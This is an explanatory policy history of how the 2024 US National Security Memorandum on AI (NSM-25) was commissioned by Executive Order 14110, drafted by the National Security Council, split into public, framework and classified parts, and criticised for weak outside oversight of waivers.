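# How the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) was commissioned, drafted and released

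## What the 2023 executive order asked for

National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, was President Joe Biden's directive to US federal agencies on artificial intelligence in national security. He signed it on 24 October 2024 and addressed it to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

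Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens by stating that it fulfills the directive in subsection 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, the order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Subsection 4.8 has fewer than 300 words and contains most of the requirements by which NSM-25 can fairly be judged as a commissioned document.

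### Orders, memoranda and the National Security Council

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to executive branch officials, on how to run their agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can generally amend or revoke it. The government has to print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, so the public can read them.

Many national security directives are classified, and some stay secret for years or decades after the administration that issued them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). A president can therefore put material into them that he could not print in the Federal Register. Each president tends to rename the directives, and Biden chose "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, a change with little legal significance. Secrecy News' *Biden Aims for "Highest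 Standards of Transparency"* (2021) reports that he defined them as a way to convey the president's decisions on national security policy.

The National Security Council (NSC) handles the staff work for such a memorandum. Congress created the council in 1947 to advise the president on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy. By law its members are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. In Washington, "the NSC" often means the White House staff who serve the council, or the process by which they get agencies to agree. The National Security Advisor, whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation, directs that staff. Jake Sullivan held the post from 2021 to January 2025.

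The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) describes how disagreements between agencies pass through successively higher committees. Interagency Policy Committees, at the assistant secretary level, handle daily business. Above them is the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned, and above that is the Principals Committee, made up of the department heads. The president makes the final decision. The phrase "interagency process", which Biden's order uses to describe how the memorandum would be made, usually means some version of this procedure.

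The last term a reader needs is "national security system". This is a legal category of information system, and it follows what the system does more than who owns it. Under the statutory definition, reproduced in NIST's *national security system* glossary entry (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency), a system qualifies if it:

- serves intelligence work, or the making and breaking of codes for national security;
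- helps commanders direct military forces;
- includes equipment built into a weapon;
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions; or
- operates at all times under the procedures that protect properly classified information.

Systems that contractors run for an agency also count. Routine business software, such as programs for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, does not qualify under the law's "critical to missions" test. The category would therefore normally exclude an ordinary payroll program at the Pentagon but would include a classified system at a civilian department.

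### Two strands from October 2022

Biden's administration had worked separately on the two subjects that Section 4.8 later joined, one of which was people's rights. On 4 October 2022 the White House's science and technology office published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", as the privacy group EPIC reported in *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). The nonbinding Blueprint called on designers and users of automated systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, among other things. The White House's *About this Document* added that the Blueprint's principles did not limit any lawful national security or intelligence activity.

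The other strand concerned China. Three days later the Commerce Department announced export controls that restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sullivan had previewed the approach in a speech on 16 September, as the law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). These rules had legal force, but they limited what a rival could acquire and did not govern how American soldiers and spies might use AI.

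### Why national security systems got a separate document

Executive Order 14110 made part of the Blueprint binding. In Section 10.1 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI. The rules were to require agencies to follow minimum practices when an AI system affected people's rights or safety, drawn where appropriate from the Blueprint and NIST's AI risk framework. His examples included assessing data quality, checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and offering human review of adverse decisions.

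OMB issued the rules as memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, exactly 150 days after the order. In the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) told agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days, and most of them to keep yearly inventories of their AI uses. But Section 2(c), a single sentence, excludes AI that is a component of a national security system.

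OMB had no real choice about that sentence, because Section 10.1(i) of Biden's order reserves such AI for "the proposed National Security Memorandum described in subsection 4.8". Other parts of the order also exclude national security systems. OMB's new interagency council on AI was not to coordinate the use of AI in them, and Section 4.1 of the order, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), excludes them from NIST's guidelines for adversarial testing of AI.

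Section 10.1(i) doesn't explain the split. The closest explanation is a footnote in M-24-10, where Young wrote that other policy already governs these systems. She cited the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence agencies' principles of AI ethics. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws behind M-24-10, places no requirements on the intelligence agencies and exempts the Defense Department from its inventory of AI uses. Together, the footnote and the Act suggest that Biden's drafters followed a boundary that Congress and the agencies had already drawn, though they don't prove that a single set of rules would have been unworkable.

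Members of the public objected to where the boundary lay. OMB published draft rules on 1 November 2023, received 208 written submissions, and responded to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). A number of commenters thought the definition of a national security system was too broad. They feared that an agency could escape the rules by giving a system a trivial security purpose, and they named law enforcement and immigration as areas where this might happen. Others asked how the rules would treat systems with both security and ordinary functions, or wanted the exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies removed.

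OMB replied mainly that the executive order left it no choice. It added that agencies cannot apply the label lightly, because the law limits the grounds for it and the label brings strict cybersecurity controls. The point about cybersecurity is weaker than it looks, because the controls make a mislabeled system expensive to run and hard to break into but don't give travelers or immigrants any notice that AI helped decide their cases. OMB's better answer was that the second document would supply its own safeguards. That document had not yet been made public in March 2024, so the strength of the objection depended on what the NSC would write.

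### Section 4.8, clause by clause

The section opens by stating its purpose as "a coordinated executive branch approach to managing AI's security risks". Biden put the National Security Advisor and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy in charge. The deputy chief was a White House aide outside the NSC's chain of command, whom Biden also told, in the same order, to convene a task force on hiring AI talent across the government. The pairing gave someone with a wider policy brief a formal role in a document that the national security staff might otherwise have kept to themselves.

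They were to oversee an interagency process to develop "a proposed National Security Memorandum on AI" and submit it to the president within 270 days. The order then describes the memorandum's contents in three sentences.

The memorandum had to cover how agencies govern AI that is part of a national security system, and also AI used "for military and intelligence purposes". The second category extended its scope beyond national security systems, which are all that OMB's exclusion covers, so an AI tool with a military purpose that ran on an ordinary system could come under both M-24-10 and the new memorandum. The memorandum also had to take into account current efforts to govern AI in national security systems, which in practice meant building on policies like those in Young's footnote. It had to outline actions for the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and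 "other relevant agencies" to address both the risks and the potential benefits of AI.

After that come the two required subjects.

Clause (a) required the memorandum to give the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other relevant agencies guidance on the "continued adoption" of AI for their missions, which implies that they were already using it. That guidance had to include "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices" for uses that may affect the rights or safety of US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people. When OMB quoted this passage to reassure its commenters, it ended the quotation before those limits, which made the promise look a little broader than the one Biden had made.

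The order asked for "specific" practices without defining which ones would qualify. Biden had listed the kinds of safeguard he wanted for civilian agencies in Section 10.1, but for national security he left that choice to the drafters, along with the question of when a foreigner's rights should count. Much of what people later argued about in NSM-25 and the governance framework published alongside it was therefore still undecided when he signed the order.

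Clause (b) required the memorandum to direct "continued actions" against the use of AI by adversaries and other foreign actors where it threatened the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or the security of the United States and its allies. The order again used the word "continued", and the chip controls were already a year old. The clause lists no threats or countermeasures and, unlike clause (a), does not mention rights.

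Section 4.8 also omits some points that later mattered a good deal. Biden did not say whether the memorandum should be public, classified or a mixture. He did not ask for anything on the private companies that build the most capable models, although the sentence about "risks and potential benefits" is broad enough to cover them.

### The deadline, and a test of the finished work

The 270-day deadline, counted from 30 October 2023, was 26 July 2024. Any account that gives a June deadline is wrong, because 30 June was day 244. Several other tasks in the order were also due on 26 July, including NIST's guidelines on safe AI development and a Commerce Department report on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

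The order required two aides to give the president a draft by that date. It set no deadline for Biden to sign it, and he was free to send it back or ignore it. He signed NSM-25 on day 360, 90 days after the draft was due. Nobody can tell from those dates alone whether the aides were late, because the draft could have arrived on time and spent three months in revision, or it could have arrived in October. The gap had a practical effect, because for almost seven months after M-24-10, civilian agencies had new government-wide rules on AI while national security systems still ran under the older policies of their own agencies.

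The assignment comes down to six questions:

1. Did the National Security Advisor and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy oversee a process that involved the agencies?
2. Did a proposed memorandum reach the president by 26 July 2024?
3. Does the memorandum govern AI in national security systems and in other military and intelligence uses, taking existing policies into account?
4. Does it set out actions for the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and other relevant agencies?
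5. Does it guide the adoption of AI and require specific safeguards where rights or safety are at stake?
6. Does it direct action against adversaries' use of AI?

Anyone with the memorandum's text can check whether it gives the State Department something to do and whether its safeguards are specific. The date a draft reached Biden is harder to check, because the evidence has to come from White House papers or from people who were there.

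## How the National Security Council drafted the memorandum

Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the Deputy Chief of Staff, had nine months to turn Section 4.8 into a text that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the civilian departments could all accept. The rules for this process and most of the resulting memorandum are public. Because the drafts, the agencies' comments and the meeting dates remain unpublished, any account of the drafting has to rely on a few remarks by officials and the wording of the memorandum itself.

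### The route through the committees

Biden set out the procedure in National Security Memorandum 2 (NSM-2), which he signed on 4 February 2021. The NSC staff normally write the first draft of a directive like NSM-25 and send it to the agencies for comment. Agency officials then work through the wording in an Interagency Policy Committee (these replaced Trump's Policy Coordination Committees, as Secrecy News noted). The text then goes to the deputies, the principals (whose meetings the National Security Advisor chairs) and finally the president, with each level resolving any issues the level below could not.

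An agency that dislikes a sentence therefore has several chances to soften it. The phrase "as appropriate" appears more than 25 times in NSM-25, partly out of lawyers' habit and probably also because agencies bargained over the wording.

The regular membership of these committees did not suit the subject well. According to Bellinger (2021), Biden's *National Security Memorandum 2* made the NSC's legal adviser a full member of the Deputies Committee, a stronger position than the post had under Obama. But the commerce secretary and the OMB director attended only when the topic called for them. OMB had written the civilian AI rules, and Commerce housed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models with their developers. Both agencies very likely had a say, since Biden addressed the memorandum to their heads and gave Commerce a good deal of work in it.

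The memorandum mentions the NSM-2 process once, in section 4.2(e), where Biden required the Deputies Committee to use it to approve the companion governance framework. The memorandum itself presumably also went through the Deputies Committee and then to the Principals Committee, but there is no public record of a meeting on it.

Nine months was a short time to draft the memorandum by the government's standards. Ben Buchanan, the White House Special Advisor for AI, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and a few colleagues began pressing for chip controls in 2021 and got them in October 2022. He said the theory was settled long before then, and that getting the government to act was the slow part.

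### From October 2023 to October 2024

The dates that can be fixed are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which started the 270-day clock.
- 29 January 2024: Reed convened the White House AI Council, and agencies reported that they had finished the order's 90-day tasks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).
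- February 2024: Conrad Stosz, then OMB's director of AI, told the trade publication MeriTalk that the memorandum would "direct risk management practices" for national security AI that affects Americans' rights and safety.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issued M-24-10, the civilian rules.
- 29 April 2024: Agencies reported the 180-day tasks complete and on schedule, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024).
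- June 2024: Maher Bitar, a senior NSC official, said the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay classified. The remark appears in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.
- 23 July 2024: EPIC (2024) announced that it had joined a coalition letter asking for safeguards in the memorandum.
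- 26 July 2024: The deadline fell, and the White House said that agencies had met it.
- September 2024: Sullivan and other senior aides met executives from AI, chip, data center and utility companies about energy and construction.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signed NSM-25.

In a public interview on 9 December 2024, Buchanan said of the executive order, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time," and he counted the memorandum among them (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

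The record supports the claim that the NSC delivered the proposed memorandum, which is what the order required, on time. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments, as agencies meet more executive*, a story about the announcements of 26 July, reports that a White House spokesperson confirmed that the memorandum had gone to the president and that the unclassified parts would come out later. MeriTalk also reported that the NSC had delivered it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that agencies had finished every 270-day task, but it describes many finished projects without mentioning the memorandum. All of this evidence comes from the White House, which was reporting on whether it had met its own deadlines. Still, the spokesperson's statement was specific, and it was made at the time,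 before officials could know how long the signature would take.

The claim is less precise when applied to the finished memorandum. On 30 October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) reported more than one hundred actions completed "on schedule" and listed the issuing of NSM-25 among the year's achievements. This could easily suggest that the signed text had met a deadline, when only the proposal had one.

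No official has publicly explained the 90-day gap, and what happened during it is mostly unknown. Sullivan and the president's science adviser briefed Biden on AI on 26 July. FedScoop reported that they discussed national security, but did not report whether they discussed the draft. Biden may have wanted changes, agencies may have reopened old arguments, or the staff may have been waiting for the framework and a suitable occasion.

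Two weak clues suggest that the text was fairly settled by late summer. First, Buchanan said the September meeting with executives took place before the memorandum "because we knew it was coming", and the meeting's subject matches the task on AI infrastructure that Biden gave the Chief of Staff's office in section 3.1. Second, the latest document that the memorandum cites by date is a directive of 30 April 2024. The memorandum has a passage on buying AI but doesn't mention the purchasing rules that OMB published in October, though this could just mean that nobody updated the citations.

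### Who took part

No lead author is on record. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, delivered at the release, Sullivan (2024) thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for their "blood, sweat, toil, and tears". His thanks are the best public evidence that the process involved the agencies. Reed's own contribution is less clear. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Reed, Sullivan and the president had given his team political cover "at every turn", but he was describing their AI work in general.

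Buchanan has talked more about the text than any other participant. "We worked on the President's National Security Memorandum on AI," he told ChinaTalk in late 2025, without saying who "we" were or which parts he wrote. He had been the NSC's director for technology and national security before moving to the office of the White House Chief of Staff, so he had worked on both sides of the partnership that Section 4.8 set up. Bitar was close enough to the drafting to describe the memorandum's audiences and its classified portion by June, though he may not have written any of it.

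Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins are often mentioned alongside Buchanan. He described them as the small group that shared his views on computing power in 2021 and worked toward the chip controls, but he did not credit any of them with NSM-25 when he named them. Chhabra was the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. A memorandum on AI would have fallen within that job, but this is not evidence that he helped write it.

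### The letter of July 2024

Twelve organizations and three individuals signed the letter that EPIC announced on 23 July. The Brennan Center (2024), which published the letter, was one of them, as were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The signatories addressed it to Sullivan and Reed. Their main worry was that agencies would use AI to decide whom to watch, search at the border, put on a watchlist or even kill, under programs that nobody had properly tested.

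They asked Biden to take M-24-10 as the baseline and to build on it. Their main requests compare with the signed memorandum as follows.

| Request | What Biden ordered in NSM-25 |
|---|---|
| Match the standards of M-24-10 | The governance framework must be "as consistent as possible" with OMB's policies, where feasible |
| Deal with bias | Agencies must mitigate discrimination and harmful bias in "high impact" uses |
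| Ban or heavily restrict the most dangerous uses | The framework must set out prohibited uses; the memorandum lists none |
| Disclose which systems are covered and how agencies use them | The framework is public, and departments publish guidance where feasible; inventories go to agency heads and the National Security Advisor |
| Report regularly to Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies report yearly to the president, with no new reports to Congress or the board |
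| Allow waivers only if strictly necessary and for a limited time | Agencies write waiver processes that balance safeguards against mission needs, with no time limit |
| Limit data collection | Defense and intelligence agencies review their policies on models trained on personal data, with no new limit |

The signatories got most of the safeguards they wanted agencies to run themselves, but few that would let outsiders check the results. They had warned that the national security agencies should not "grade [their] own homework" and had urged the administration to work with Congress on a stronger outside overseer. NSM-25 does not provide for one. The ACLU's Patrick Toomey made the same complaint after the release, telling FedScoop that these agencies "must not be left to police themselves".

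There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, since inventories of intelligence tools could show an adversary what the tools can do. Biden also told the agencies to be as open as classification allowed. But secrecy doesn't explain the absence of reports to Congress, whose intelligence committees regularly receive classified material.

The letter probably had little influence on the parts of the memorandum that matched its requests. It became public only three days before the draft was due, and Stosz had already described rules on rights and safety in February. By October he was head of policy at the AI Safety Institute, and in GovCIO's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* he presented the memorandum as building on OMB's March rules. The drafters seem to have planned early on to align the memorandum with those rules.

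### What the drafters chose to write about

Section 4.8 called for a document about AI in general, but the memorandum is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In section 1(d), Biden described "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that had happened mostly outside government, and he told the government to urgently consider what it meant for national security.

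Buchanan explained the choice by saying he expected defense officials to respond, correctly, that they had been doing AI for decades. They had funded much of the early research, and they used supervised learning, in which a system learns one task from labeled examples. He summarized the memorandum's reply as "That's good, that's really good, but that's also not enough." General-purpose models can do many tasks and are made by private companies that the Pentagon neither funds nor directs. He told ChinaTalk that the practical test was how soon after a company released a new model the agencies could run it in classified systems.

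That argument is a good case for urgency but a weaker reason to say so little about older systems. CSIS found that the memorandum "mostly ignores" the AI of 2012 to 2022, including face recognition. Biometric surveillance and risk scoring, two of the uses that the July signatories most wanted to restrict, had long relied on those older techniques. Although the strategy did not focus on older systems, the safeguards in section 4.2 and in the framework apply to AI of every kind.

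Officials told CSIS that some of the first US strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space, from the early Cold War, had directly inspired the drafters. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms buildup against the Soviet Union. It isn't clear that the officials named that paper. When Gregory Allen of CSIS raised it in December, Buchanan declined the comparison ("we will not put ourselves in that category"), though he placed AI on a par with the earlier technologies.

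The comparison with NSC-68 is useful mainly for showing how the two documents differ. NSM-25 proposes no arms buildup. Buchanan pointed out that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had paid for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, so the government understood those technologies and helped shape them. With frontier AI, it had to persuade the companies. NSC-68 could recommend that the government build more of something it owned, whereas NSM-25 has long passages on visas, permits and voluntary testing.

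The drafters also avoided naming China, and the memorandum refers instead to "competitors" and "strategic competitors." One of the officials who briefed reporters did mention "countries like China" as a reason to speed up adoption, according to AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024). None of the officials gave a public reason for the omission. CSIS noted that some provisions might complement diplomacy with Beijing, and pointed to the talks on AI safety that the two governments had held in Geneva in May 2024. The drafters most likely left China's name out because calling it the adversary would have made those talks a little more awkward, and readers in both capitals would know which country was meant anyway, but this is still a guess.

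The last big choice was to make the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, both before and after they release a model. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency was to build classified tests for cyber threats. Agencies that wanted to use a model remained responsible for judging whether it suited them.

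White House officials called this a "formal charter" for the institute. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) justified it by saying that Americans need to know when they can trust AI systems, and that industry should deal with one office staffed by technical experts. Buchanan added that people at the companies had told him they lacked expertise that the government had, for example on AI and biology. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test models before release.

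"Charter" is somewhat too strong a word. The institute could not compel a company to submit anything, and the memorandum made the testing goal "subject to private sector cooperation". Any sitting president could also revoke the memorandum, and the charter with it.

### The text against the assignment

Section 4.8 raises six questions about the finished work. Two are about process, and officials say that the agencies took part and that the proposal arrived by 26 July. The answers to the other four depend on the text.

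The memorandum governs AI in national security systems and builds on existing policy, but it covers other military uses more narrowly than Biden's order had suggested. Its safeguards apply to "covered agencies", which it defines as the intelligence agencies, plus any other agency when it uses AI as part of a national security system. An Army unit that runs a military AI tool on an ordinary system therefore seems to fall only under OMB's M-24-10. The drafters left that part of their assignment to OMB.

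The order assigned a task to every department it named. The State Department, for instance, had 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms.

Biden listed minimum safeguard practices for high-impact uses: weighing benefits against risks, checking data quality, testing, countering bias, training and overseeing the people involved, and continued monitoring. The list is specific enough to meet the order's request, although he left most of the detail to the framework. He also dropped the order's limit on protection for people other than US persons, which it had promised only "in appropriate contexts". The memorandum's definition of high-impact AI refers to human rights and safety without distinguishing by nationality.

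Outsiders can't fully check the last item, action against adversaries' use of AI, because most of it is in the classified annex. The public text is largely about a related but different problem, stopping foreign spies from stealing American AI.

The drafters went well beyond the assignment. Biden made helping skilled foreign AI workers enter the country lawfully a national security priority, and told Sullivan to convene agencies within 90 days on faster visa processing. He told intelligence officials to find weak points in the AI supply chain, including chips. He also told the White House Chief of Staff's office to speed up permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. The stated reason was that AI development now depends on huge amounts of computing, and Buchanan added that total US electricity demand had barely grown in about 25 years. CSIS read the verb "coordinate" in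 the permitting passage as an admission that Congress and the states hold much of the authority.

None of this was in Section 4.8, but it had some basis in the order, which had already dealt with AI talent and model testing in other sections that the memorandum cites. The additions turned a commission for security rules into a national strategy of nearly 40 pages, with most of the rules in a separate document.

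### Did the same people write both?

At the CSIS event in December 2024, Allen told Buchanan that an earlier panelist had found the executive order and the AI Bill of Rights so different from NSM-25 that another administration might have written them. Buchanan replied with Walt Whitman's line about containing multitudes. "It was written by the same people," he said. "I think they're consistent." He said the AI Bill of Rights set out an aspiration, the order made part of it concrete across society but included little on national security, and the memorandum covered that subject. He attributed any apparent tension to a disagreement about whether safety slows technology or speeds it up.

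His claim that "the same people" wrote the documents can apply at most to the order and the memorandum, because in the same answer he credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and the White House science office. Texts by the same people can also differ in emphasis. In the line-by-line commentary that the think tank CNAS (2024) published the day after the release, Paul Scharre observed that much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind competitors. He thought it significant that Biden also acknowledged that AI could do harm by accident.

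The panelist had noticed a real change of emphasis, but the ideas behind it were not new to Biden's staff. The executive order drew more on the Blueprint of October 2022, while NSM-25 drew more on the thinking about computing power and China behind the chip controls issued the same month.

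## What was published and what was classified

Biden's staff divided NSM-25 into three parts: a public memorandum of nearly 40 pages, a public governance framework of 12 pages, and a classified annex of unknown length. The 2023 order had left open how much to publish, and a wholly secret directive would have been normal for the subject. Officials had decided to combine public and classified parts by June 2024, when Bitar spoke of "many audiences" and a classified portion, but no participant has publicly explained why the White House preferred this.

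### Why most of the text was public

Bitar didn't name the audiences. CSIS inferred four: federal agencies, American AI companies, allies and rivals.

The public memorandum's intended readers most likely included federal agencies, because the executive order had asked for guidance for them. But most agencies could have received it through classified channels, so reaching them was not much of a reason to publish. Reaching AI companies was a better reason. Biden wanted them to submit models for testing, guard their secrets against foreign spies and sell to the Pentagon, nearly all of it voluntarily, and most of their employees have no security clearance.

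The written justification for the October 2022 chip controls focused on the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, some allies found this too weak a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy, and NSM-25 finally gave them the larger reason, that Washington considered frontier AI critical to its strategic position. CSIS also expected analysts in China and Russia to study the text closely, and most of what they would find was a plan to outcompete them.

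CSIS left out the American public, which officials clearly also had in mind. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the release, a senior official said the safeguards should preserve "public trust". Asked about binding rules for companies, an official replied that the memorandum was mainly about "making commitments ourselves as a government". The public would need to be able to read those commitments for them to build much trust.

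### What is known about the annex

The best evidence of the annex's contents is section 1(a) of the memorandum, where Biden wrote that the annex covers "additional sensitive national security issues, including countering adversary use of AI" that endangers the United States. The word "including" implies that the annex also covers other subjects, which he didn't name.

Section 6 shows that the annex contained orders as well as analysis. Biden told the heads of seven bodies to report to him within 270 days, and then yearly for at least five years, on what they had done on their tasks in every section, "including this memorandum's classified annex". The seven were the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the US mission to the United Nations and the aid agency USAID. He gave all seven the same instruction, so it doesn't show which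 of them had tasks in the annex.

On the press call, one official went slightly further, saying that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". AFP and Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) both reported the statement, but from the same briefing, so the coverage isn't independent confirmation. The official was in a position to know, but this was one sentence from an anonymous speaker, and "adversary threats" is a looser phrase than the one Biden signed, since it could also cover the theft of American AI.

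The weakest evidence comes from a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2024), *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo*. Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, had attended the release the day before. He listed a classified document among the products and said "I understand" that it "relates to export controls", but he said he hadn't seen it and didn't name a source. It is also unclear whether he meant the annex or a separate paper. He had read the public documents only once, and he got two dates in their history wrong, including the deadline for the draft.

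One exchange on the press call is consistent with what Gavoor had heard. A reporter asked whether export controls were part of the memorandum, and an official answered that it emphasized "at a high level" the importance of maintaining them and adapting to attempts to get around them. The public text never mentions export controls. The official may have been referring to the annex, or may have been loosely describing the public passages on protecting American technology, so the answer doesn't confirm what Gavoor had heard.

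The drafters very probably used the annex to deal with most of the second subject required by Section 4.8. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarizes that subject as "potential uses of AI by adversaries and other foreign actors", which is very close to Biden's description of the annex. Biden gave no reason for the secrecy beyond the word "sensitive". The usual reason would apply, because an adversary could learn from a published list of countermeasures which of its activities the United States has noticed.

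No part of the annex appears to have become public since, whether through declassification, a leak or a records request. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) opened a lawsuit for records on the National Security Agency's use of AI, but the ACLU filed it in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. When Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, the White House ordered a new classified annex within 90 days and disclosed nothing about the old one.

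### Why the framework was a separate document

Biden put the rules on prohibited and risky uses of AI in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), mainly because it would be easier to change than the memorandum itself. Amending a presidential memorandum normally takes another presidential decision, but the framework allowed the Deputies Committee to update the rules at one of its own meetings, without the president's signature. An official on the press call expected the framework to need continuous updating and said the drafters had tried to make this possible "in real time".

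People with different worries liked the arrangement. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, collected experts' reactions the day after the release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the separation good tactics because the rules could evolve with the technology. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted officials to keep reassessing the restrictions so they would not unduly limit useful work. The process allowed for both, since the deputies could loosen a rule as easily as tighten it.

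In section 4.2(e) of the memorandum, Biden required the framework and any successor to include, among other things, a list of prohibited uses, minimum practices for "high-impact" uses and a chief AI officer in each agency. The deputies could rewrite the list, but they couldn't abolish it without the president's approval.

The framework was also meant to get agencies to use more AI, though its title doesn't suggest this. An official on the press call described a "paradoxical" pattern in which agencies experiment less when nobody has told them what they may do. CSIS attributed this to the caution of people in large bureaucracies, who worry about breaking a rule they have never heard of. This is plausible, though neither the official nor CSIS gave an example of a project that had stalled for this reason.

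The best-known of the nine prohibitions forbids agencies to use AI with the aim of removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond automated launch to the advice and warnings that reach the president beforehand. Agencies could still use AI to sift radar data, for example, provided that people stayed involved at the critical steps. The White House didn't define how much a person must do to count as "in the loop".

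### What a chief AI officer could waive

Nobody could waive the nuclear rule or the other eight prohibitions. Waivers applied to the second tier of rules, which set minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing a system in realistic conditions before using it. High-impact uses included labeling someone a suspected terrorist and using biometrics alone to track people in real time for military or police action.

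An agency's chief AI officer could set aside one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer had to consult colleagues such as the agency's privacy and civil liberties staff, and then find in writing that following the practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or
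- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The second ground is by far the easiest to meet, because almost any safeguard slows an operation and the agency itself decides when the delay is unacceptable.

The White House put controls on officers' power to grant waivers. An officer couldn't delegate this power, had to tell the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days of granting a waiver, and had to review every waiver each year. A waiver lasted a year at most, which partly met the July 2024 letter's request for a time limit. But officers could renew their waivers, and the framework set no limit on how many times.

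A bigger weakness is that a chief AI officer under pressure to deploy a system could both evaluate it and excuse it from some of the tests. CSIS noted that the waiver power greatly raised the standing of these officers across the national security agencies, but they also had to promote AI in their agencies and remove barriers to its use. They normally chaired the board that oversaw AI, and the framework names them as possible independent evaluators of high-impact systems, provided they had no direct part in building them.

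### Who could check compliance

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser to the NSC, objected in Just Security's collection that the memorandum included no external oversight and no duty to report to Congress. She calls AI in national security a "double black box" because the algorithms are hard to understand and the agencies that use them work in secret. She argued that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to someone at a distance from them, and she urged Congress to find out how the executive branch was carrying out the memorandum.

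Deeks also wanted a high bar for waivers and suggested that an NSC-led group review high-impact operations, as such groups reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The framework requires notice to the National Security Advisor after a waiver, which is much less than prior review by other agencies.

Other contributors agreed with Deeks about oversight. Brianna Rosen objected that intelligence agencies would both run the waiver process and judge their own performance. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center wrote that the work would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and that outsiders couldn't tell which programs came under the framework and which under OMB's civilian rules. Patel's organization and the ACLU had signed the July letter, so their disappointment was predictable. The criticism from Deeks and Rosen carries more weight because both had worked at the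 NSC and thought well of much of the memorandum.

Against this, the two public documents required a fair number of records:

| Record | Who was to receive it |
|---|---|
| Each department's own rules for AI in national security systems | The public where feasible, with classified annexes allowed |
| Uses that a department added to the prohibited or high-impact lists | The public, with classified annexes allowed |
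| Number of waivers granted and still active | The public, every year |
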